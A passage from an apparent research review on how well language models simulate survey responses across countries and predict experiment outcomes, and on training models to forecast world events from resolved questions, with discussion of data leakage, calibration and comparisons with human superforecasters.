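where p and q are the real and predicted shares and m is their average. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and the example scores 0.76.

### Well-documented and poorly documented countries

Two studies from 2023 shaped this research. Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls, and Durmus and colleagues compared them with surveys from many countries. Wang (2026) summarises their results in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Models trained with human feedback came closest to the views of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. Across countries, the models matched some national populations better than others, and naming a country in the prompt changed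 their answers without making them accurate.

The broadest recent comparison, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), tested nine open models on 160 questions from the World Values Survey, a global survey of attitudes, across 59 countries. The models' answers were most similar to those of real respondents in Australia, North America and Europe, and less similar in Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, similarity was higher in countries with higher incomes and more internet use.

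Accuracy typically differed less between countries than between models. The nine models had mean similarities ranging from 0.54 to 0.74, while the standard deviation between countries for the most accurate model was only about 0.04. The similarities are averages over 160 questions, and the errors on some questions were large. More than 95% of Iraqis said that they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the most accurate model predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its predictions for Iraq were closer to the real American answers than to the real Iraqi ones.

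Wang tested two small models on the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and 685 people from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the real and simulated country averages. When the description included only each person's age and gender, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but a profile with 20 variables, including the country, produced only 0.44. The models relied almost entirely on a general expectation about each country.

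For a European country without a survey, the average of its regional neighbours' survey answers would be a better guess than this expectation. Predicting a country's average this way gave a correlation of 0.55, about the same as the model achieved from the country's name alone. But the typical error was 6% of the length of the answer scale, against 18% for the model with full profiles.

Some studies report much higher correlations because they pool all questions, just as pooling countries raises the R² of a wealth map. Pooling the questions in Wang's data raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.82, because questions with longer answer scales usually have higher averages in every country.

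The wording of the answer scale also affects the results. The model ranked countries in the wrong order on 11 questions, and on 10 of them a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. Most prompts gave only the range of numbers. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, most of these reversals disappeared. Two studies can therefore get different results for how well a model predicts survey answers in Europe because they presented the answer scale differently.

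### Newer models and local languages

Newer models do not seem clearly better at this task. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used 10,000 answers from 12 countries to six World Values Survey questions. The models had to predict each person's exact answer from a description that included their general values. The table also shows the spread of the predictions as a share of the standard deviation of the real answers.

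| Model | Correct answers | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Each question's most common answer, for everyone | 52.6% | none |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 87% |
| Tulu 3 70B, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 50% |

With only six questions, the 95% intervals are about 13 points wide, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model for its generation, and the table includes none of the strongest models of 2026. Still, no model without fine-tuning clearly beat always giving the most common answer.

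The gap between countries also shows little sign of closing as models improve. In Jian and colleagues' study, accuracy varied most across countries for the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, and least for the small ChatGLM3-6B. Ziaei compared successive training stages of one model and found that training it to follow instructions opened a gap in spread between Western and other countries.

Prompting in the local language sometimes helps. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. When asked in Arabic, it gave security 79%, much closer to the 90% of Jordanians who chose it. Across 27 countries, prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually raised accuracy, but Llama 3 models became less accurate in Arabic-speaking countries. Four of the eight models became more accurate overall without their accuracy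 varying more between countries. The other four improved mainly in one language group, so their accuracy varied between countries as much as before or more.

Giving models real answers from the local population helped more reliably. Jian and colleagues added to each prompt the same group's answers to three related questions. This raised accuracy for most models, and it cut the relative spread in accuracy between countries from 4.9% to 2.6% for the model that had misjudged Iraq. However, the method needs survey data from the country, which silicon sampling was supposed to replace.

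### How accuracy grows with survey data

Fine-tuning uses such data on a larger scale. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP from American polls by the Pew Research Center. It has 3,229 training questions, each with the answer shares of 22 groups such as Southerners or Republicans, for about 70,000 examples in total. They fine-tuned models on SubPOP and tested them on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

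| Prediction | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed roughly half of the accuracy gap between prompting a model and surveying a new sample of real people. On the other Pew questions, it also made the small model almost as accurate as one ten times its size, so the data mattered more on those questions than the extra computing power a larger model needs.

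Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Accuracy was still rising at the full amount of data, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much would lower Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07. If the number of groups stayed the same, this would take about 80,000 questions. On their curve, each doubling of the data removes about 7% of the remaining distance.

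This learning curve is uncertain, like others extended far beyond the data. A curve that levels off at 0.08 would fit the results about equally well but reach only about 0.084 with 25 times the data.

Surveying more people would not substitute for asking more questions. With 1,000 respondents, a share of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, much less than the models' typical errors. A larger sample would make the training answers slightly more precise, but it would not show the model how people respond to a new topic. Larger samples would help more with small groups, because a survey may include only a few dozen of their members.

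### Groups, countries and questions left out of training

SubPOP's fine-tuned models also worked almost as well for groups that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning closed 45% of the gap between prompting and real samples for age groups, which the team had left out, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data. This is an easy test of transfer, because the training data already included answers from Americans over 65 as Southerners, graduates or Republicans.

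In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 6,841 examples from the World Values Survey, covering 46 countries and 150 questions. They held out eight African countries and a separate set of questions for testing. As a check, they also ran the test with the name of a random other country in each prompt. The table gives the similarity scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

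| Test | Prompted | Fine-tuned, wrong country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Answers to new questions were harder to predict than answers from new countries. The model had seen how 46 other countries answered each familiar question, but it had seen no answers to the new questions. The relevant number of examples is therefore 46 for new countries and 150 for new questions.

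Most of the improvement from fine-tuning did not depend on naming the right country. For familiar questions in Africa, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.231, and 0.176 of that remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mainly learned how people in general answer these questions. Naming the right country added the other 0.055, so the model also learned something about differences between countries, but its predictions still varied less from country to country than real answers do. Cao and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour method generally did worse than fine-tuning. In Wang's study, by contrast, using neighbouring countries worked well, and the language models were not fine-tuned.

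Fine-tuning also helped on a survey other than the World Values Survey. On Pew's international polls, it raised the same model's similarity from 0.613 to 0.755 in 11 middle-income countries, none of which the model had been trained on. Translating the prompts and training data into Chinese changed the main results only slightly, but this test used Chinese for every country rather than each country's own language.

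### Predicting the results of experiments

A language model can also predict how a text will change people's answers. In a survey experiment, some participants read a text, such as an argument for a policy, and others do not. The effect is the difference between the two groups' answers, and researchers can estimate it by simulating both groups with a language model. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. The effects that GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

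The team published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. To check whether GPT-4 had memorised results, the team separately analysed studies that were not published or posted online before the model's training data ended. The correlation remained high for these studies, which is good evidence against simple recall, although the model could still have learned from reports of similar earlier experiments.

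The predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation does not reveal. The predictions could help a charity pick the most persuasive of several messages, but not estimate how many people it would persuade. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

Other studies found similar strengths and weaknesses. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's predictions with those of 119 experts for a large experiment about emotions and gender. The correlation with the actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.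 An interaction is an effect whose size depends on another factor, such as the kind of person or situation, so predicting interactions matters when applying a result to a new population.

The 70 experiments all took place in the United States. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), which used published experiments on behaviour in everyday settings, comes closest to a test in other countries. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the correct outcome about 78% of the time but did worse for experiments in non-Western contexts. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the country from differences in topic and design. A cleaner test would run the same experiment in many countries and compare the predicted differences between countries with the real ones.

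Fine-tuning can improve predictions for new experiments too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants. They report that their best model's predictions for new studies matched the real distributions 36% better. As with Centaur, the model of psychological experiments, the relevant number of examples is the number of experiments, which was only 210 here.

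### Too little variety

The most common objection is that simulated people are too alike. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Ziaei's best model by 8 points, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the spread of real answers, compared with 70% to 87% for Western countries. A researcher using them would greatly underestimate how much Nigerians disagree.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reply that this results from too little training and is not a permanent flaw. They measure the chance that two random answers to the same question are identical. In the example with four answers, this chance is 0.26 for real people and 0.50 for the model, a ratio of 1.9. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three surveys. After fine-tuning on enough survey answers, all four had ratios close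 to 1. They also prove that the difference between the two chances must shrink to zero as the predicted distribution approaches the real one.

The training methods may explain much of the disagreement. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to reproduce observed answers, while Ziaei's best model learned to prefer one answer over another. Ziaei's main test also used the most probable answer for each person. If 60% of people with a certain description would agree with a statement, this method predicts that all of them agree, even when the model's probabilities are accurate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because drawing answers at random according to the model's probabilities raised the spread only from 50% to 51%.

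Restoring the variety doesn't guarantee that the right people give the right answers. When Wang ran the same simulation twice, 95% of the variation between simulated people within a country turned out to be random. The correlation between real and simulated individuals was never above 0.03 in the main tests, while a regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21. (The regression had an advantage, since Wang fitted it to the same answers.)

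### Stereotypes and leaked results

Wang's results also support the objection that the models repeat stereotypes. Adding a person's politics, education and income to a description that already named the country made the ranking of countries worse. However, Wang notes that a correct national average could come from stereotypes or from knowledge of surveys, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which. The source may not matter to someone who only wants to rank countries, if the ranking is right. The correlations were close to 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system.

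Predicting individuals requires more information about them. Ziaei cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, which gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only produce stereotypes, but researchers who interview someone for two hours could also ask the survey questions with little extra effort.

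Leaked results are a more serious problem for surveys than for the 70 experiments. The World Values Survey data in these studies date from 2017 to 2022, so a model's original training text may describe the answers of countries that researchers later left out of fine-tuning. One remedy is to use newer surveys, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes one on the 2025 German election, conducted after the release of the Llama 3 models it tests. Those models could not have memorised answers to that survey, but Germany is among the countries best covered by their training text.

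### Combining predictions with real answers

Researchers can also use predictions alongside a real survey. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study methods of this kind for experiments. A simple version for surveys is

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people surveyed.

Suppose a model predicts 60% support for a policy in the whole population. Among the people surveyed, it predicts 61%, but only 52% support the policy. The estimate is 60 + (52 − 61) = 51%. The real answers correct the model's bias, so the method remains valid even if the model's predictions for the country are wrong.

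The number of interviews this saves depends on the correlation r between predictions and answers across individuals. With unlimited predictions and the best possible weighting, the sampling variance is multiplied by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.7, 1,000 interviews would be about as informative as 2,000 without predictions. At the demographic regression's correlation of 0.21, they would be equivalent to about 1,050, and at the 0.03 of Wang's language models, they would be equivalent to 1,001.

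## Training on resolved world events

Prediction models can also learn from world events such as elections, coups and policy decisions, but researchers who forecast wars have long had few past cases to work with. To get more examples, several teams since 2025 have trained language models on thousands of smaller news questions whose answers are already known.

### Eight hundred coups

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses records of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years (one country in one year). Coups failed in 463 of these and succeeded in 376, so 7.8% of country-years had an attempt. Scholars have proposed hundreds of possible causes of coups, which leaves very few cases for testing each one.

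Many of these coups also have causes in common. A country whose army has seized power once may still have the conditions for another coup, and neighbouring countries may suffer from the same fall in export prices. Suppose that n events fall into groups of m, and that any two events in a group have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent events. With invented values of 12 events per group and a correlation of 0.25, the 839 country-years with an attempt are worth about 224 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, each group would count as a single event, leaving only 70.

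### Forecasting deaths in wars

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts how many people will die in armed conflicts, by country and for small squares on a map. The simplest baseline repeats each place's latest death count. That baseline is hard to beat because most places have no conflict deaths in most months, and wars usually last longer than a month, but it can never predict a new war.

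VIEWS also organises contests. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams had to submit forecasts by the end of June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, so no model could be trained on the outcomes. They had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes the organisers' simple benchmarks. One centres its forecast for every month on the number of deaths in April 2024, and another uses the country's death tolls from each of the past 12 months as the possible outcomes.

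Beating the 12-month benchmark is a better sign that a model has learned something about conflict than beating the April benchmark. The April benchmark assumes a Poisson distribution, so if 100 people died in April, it puts nearly all of the probability between 80 and 120 deaths. Monthly deaths in a war can easily fall to 20 or rise to 300. The 12-month benchmark allows for such swings if they happened in the past year.

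*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS forecast for the first half of 2023 with the previous year's deaths along the border between Kenya and Somalia. The forecast looked much like a blurred version of the previous year's map. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The paper's own model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such squares.

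Blurring can reduce a forecast's error, though, when the location of an attack is uncertain. Suppose an attack will kill 40 people in one of four squares, each equally likely. Forecasting 10 deaths in every square gives a total squared error of 1,200, while forecasting all 40 in one guessed square gives an expected total of 2,400. The blurred forecast is better by this measure, even though it predicts more than seven deaths in all four squares and only one will have them. The comparison also comes from a rival team and covers one border for six months. It shows how closely a VIEWS forecast can follow the recent past, but not how much VIEWS improves on a no-change forecast worldwide.

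### How a language model learns to forecast

A forecasting question is about whether a specific event will happen by a deadline, such as a parliament passing a certain law by 30 June. Researchers collect resolved questions, whose answers are known, and give the model only information from before a chosen date. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability. A scoring rule compares this probability with the outcome, and the score is the model's reward in training.

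Most teams grade forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast that a parliament will pass a law scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25. Forecasting the true probability always gives the best expected score.

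A single outcome provides very little information. If one model predicts 70% and another predicts 60% for events that really have a 70% chance, the first model's score is better by only 0.01 on average. Distinguishing this difference from chance takes about 320 independent questions.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In one version, the model answered each question four times, and training made the reasoning behind the better answers more likely.

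The standard form of this method also divides the rewards by their spread across the answers to a question. This weakens the large penalties for confident mistakes, and 39% of the resulting model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *AlphaBet* that the division can train a model toward the wrong probabilities. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once in the runs with this kind of training, because the model memorized the outcomes on a second pass.

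### Gains from a few thousand questions

Later studies used different models and sources. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a program write the questions from news articles. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a model that the forecasting company Mantic trained on such questions. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence.

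| Study | Training questions | Model size (parameters) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 14 billion | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| The same study, seven forecasts combined | 110,000 | 14 billion | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | 32 billion | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues | 3,965, about 1,028 events | 106 billion | 0.731 | 0.626 |
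| Thinking Machines | about 10,000 | 120 billion | 38.6 | 45.8 |

The first three rows give ordinary Brier scores. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which produces larger numbers. On their measure, giving every answer equal probability would score 0.771. The last row uses a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

The largest gain on the ordinary Brier scale came from the fewest questions, possibly because the 32-billion-parameter model started out with poor calibration, which is easy to correct. Before training, its score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus was hardly better than always answering 50%. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 22 percentage points, and training reduced this to 10. A gap of 22 points adds at least 0.22², or about 0.05, to the Brier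 score, so better calibration could account for much of the 0.068 gain.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can often correct calibration without thousands of examples. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research by Metaculus, reports that such a formula improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This equals the gain from 10,000 questions in the first row of the table, although the two figures come from different models and questions.

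*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), another small study, shows why the baseline matters. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and reports that the model beat every leading model tested. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference far too small to mean much with 265 test questions. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the team had removed those on which bettors were nearly certain, but the betting price still scored 0.189.

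### Learning curves for forecasting

None of these results isolates how performance changes with the number of training questions. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues comes closest, but it averaged seven forecasts only for the model trained on 110,000 questions, so part of the improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 may be due to averaging. Mantic's model stopped improving as training continued, but this shows the effect of more training steps, not more questions.

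In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on subsets of different sizes from their dataset, OpenForesight. The full dataset has 52,183 questions that ask for a short answer, such as a name, instead of yes or no. Accuracy and calibration kept improving up to the full dataset, and accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points in total.

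This is good evidence that a small model can benefit from tens of thousands of questions. But the model had no earlier training of this kind on any subject, so it may have been learning how to reason about a question and when to be unsure, as well as how to forecast. The team's main model, also with 8 billion parameters, became better calibrated on tests of science and factual knowledge too, so some of what it learned was a general skill rather than knowledge of how events unfold.

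The quality of the questions also mattered. A model trained on 10,000 carefully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 questions filtered only for leaked answers. A learning curve for one set of questions may therefore not hold for another.

### Why usable questions are scarce

A question is useful for training only if the model doesn't already know the answer. In practice, the event must have happened after the model's original training data ended. This limits researchers to a short window of recent events, and older questions become less useful with each new model. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models pretending not to know the answer differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know.

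The text given to a model can also reveal the answer. News sites update old articles, and search engines may rank pages using later information. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites and only articles published at least a month before the answer was known. Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web, but blocked betting sites and filtered pages by date and content.

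Even the choice of questions can leak answers. Suppose researchers collect resolved questions in June, and one is whether a leader will resign before December. That question can have resolved by June only if the leader has already resigned. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 test set by including only questions scheduled to close before they collected the data.

Questions from the same month are also correlated, because one war or financial crisis can decide hundreds of them. If the correlation between any two questions from a month were only 0.02, then by the formula used for coups, 1,000 questions would be worth about 48 independent ones, and 10,000 would be worth about 50. Questions from another month would add about 50 more.

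The largest datasets cover little time. The 5,120 questions in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues come from seven months, as do the 1,028 events used by Ye and colleagues. At the average rate since 1950, about three coups succeed every seven months. Even if a program wrote a thousand questions about them, a model would still have only three coups to learn from.

Training also favours questions that resolve quickly. Forecasts ranged from days to several weeks ahead in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues, and from 7 to 90 days ahead in the work of Afifi and colleagues. A question about the next ten years can take up to ten years to resolve, and the model would be long out of date by then.

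### What generated questions can supply

Writing questions from news articles solves the shortage of training questions. To build OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues had a language model draft up to three questions for each of 248,321 articles, for a total of 744,963. Another model rejected most of these, for instance because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and chose the best one for each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, so the model rewrote or discarded them. Only 7% of the drafts made it into the dataset. The filtering was necessary because training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the trained model worse at forecasting.

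Generated questions also cover more subjects than questions on betting sites, which concentrate on American politics, cryptocurrency and sport. They don't have to be yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer correctly half the time by guessing.

A question written from a news report contains some hindsight. One example in OpenForesight asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A forecaster a month earlier would first have had to ask whether Ukraine would get a new prime minister at all. Such a dataset is also less likely to include things that might have happened but didn't, because newspapers mostly report what happened. Turtel and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast date and looking up the answers afterwards.

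Researchers can also use the same event several times. Ye and colleagues asked their model about each event on several dates, with more news available each time, and this worked better than asking once. The repetition teaches the model how to respond to new evidence, but the 3,965 training tasks share only 1,028 outcomes. To account for this in testing, the team treated all forecasts of one event as a group when calculating margins of error.

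*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions about events that have not happened yet. This rules out leaked answers but requires waiting for the outcomes. None of these methods can produce more elections, wars or financial crises, or show how a ten-year forecast turned out.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters still beat AI models, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. A team of professionals also beat a team of the best AI forecasters in each of four earlier contests, held from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In three of them, the margin was larger than chance would explain.

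The gap then closed quickly on ForecastBench, a live test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate prediction records. Early in 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 out of 100 on questions from betting and forecasting sites, and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. A system from Cassi AI ranked above them on the questions from betting and forecasting sites.

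Finding no difference between two forecasters does not prove that they are equally good. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human result. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

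The questions from betting and forecasting sites have another weakness. ForecastBench tells forecasters the current market price, so two forecasters who mostly repeat it will get nearly the same score, whatever their abilities. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had convincingly beaten this price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, the models' scores also moved close to the market's, and none reliably beat it.

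An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Leaked answers cannot explain the result, since the questions concerned future events. But answering more questions helps a forecaster's rank in this tournament. In spring 2026, one AI forecaster ranked 33rd among 1,130 humans, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. It beat most of the field because most people answered few questions. The winner of a single tournament may also have been lucky, so the result shows that AI can compete with the best humans but not that it is consistently better.

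### Larger models or more questions

Most of the progress in live tests seems to have come from better general models. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the choice of model made the biggest difference in the first four Metaculus tournaments for AI. A simple program that asked a leading model once could finish in the top five. Better research tools and combining several forecasts improved results about as much as nine months of progress in general models. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup with a model that had no special training in forecasting.

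Training on resolved questions has mainly helped smaller models catch up. Turtel and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.179, beating a model seven times its size from the same family, which scored 0.211 (lower is better). Mantic's model was worse than all the leading models tested before training and slightly better than them afterwards. In the best combination of models that Mantic found, the trained model received 40% of the weight because its mistakes differed from the others'.

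One exception to this division is Torchcast, the company whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, which uses both commercial models and models it trained itself. Examples of world events may also still be important to the success of general models, which were trained on accounts of decades of elections and wars, including many of the 839 country-years with coup attempts. A few thousand resolved questions may be enough to teach a model to use this knowledge, but they could hardly replace it.

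### New topics, regions and longer horizons

Forecasting skill carries over to new sources of questions. After training on generated questions, Turtel and colleagues' model improved more on human-written Metaculus questions (by 0.068) than on new generated ones (by 0.045). Ye and colleagues' model improved by about 14% on both new Polymarket questions and a separate benchmark. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions from later months and different newspapers, including Al Jazeera and India's NDTV, and it outperformed a much larger general model on their version of the Brier score.

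The form of the questions mattered more than their source. Training only on questions that ask for a name or a place did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues had to add 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training set to improve forecasts on both types.

These tests do not show how well the skill transfers to an unfamiliar region or topic, because the training news already covered many countries and subjects. A stricter test would remove every question about one region from training and ask only about that region. Countries with little news in English could also be harder to predict because the model finds less evidence about them. Better research by the model can partly make up for this. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), one company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question in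 the Metaculus Cup.

The outcomes of longer-range forecasts, up to 2028, were not yet known, so Chandak and colleagues tested whether the forecasts were consistent. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Their paper reports that training reduced two measures of inconsistency by 44% and 19%, while a table in the blog post *OpenForecaster* gives 15% and 4%. In that table, inconsistency between an event and its opposite increased. Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy, since a model that always answers 50% would be perfectly consistent about an event and its opposite.

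Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system's record on questions that resolve within weeks gives little evidence about whether 7% is right, even though its reasons sound sensible.

Governments and companies often need to know how an event depends on a decision, for example how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Resolved questions are a poor source of training for conditional forecasting because, as with aid projects, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.
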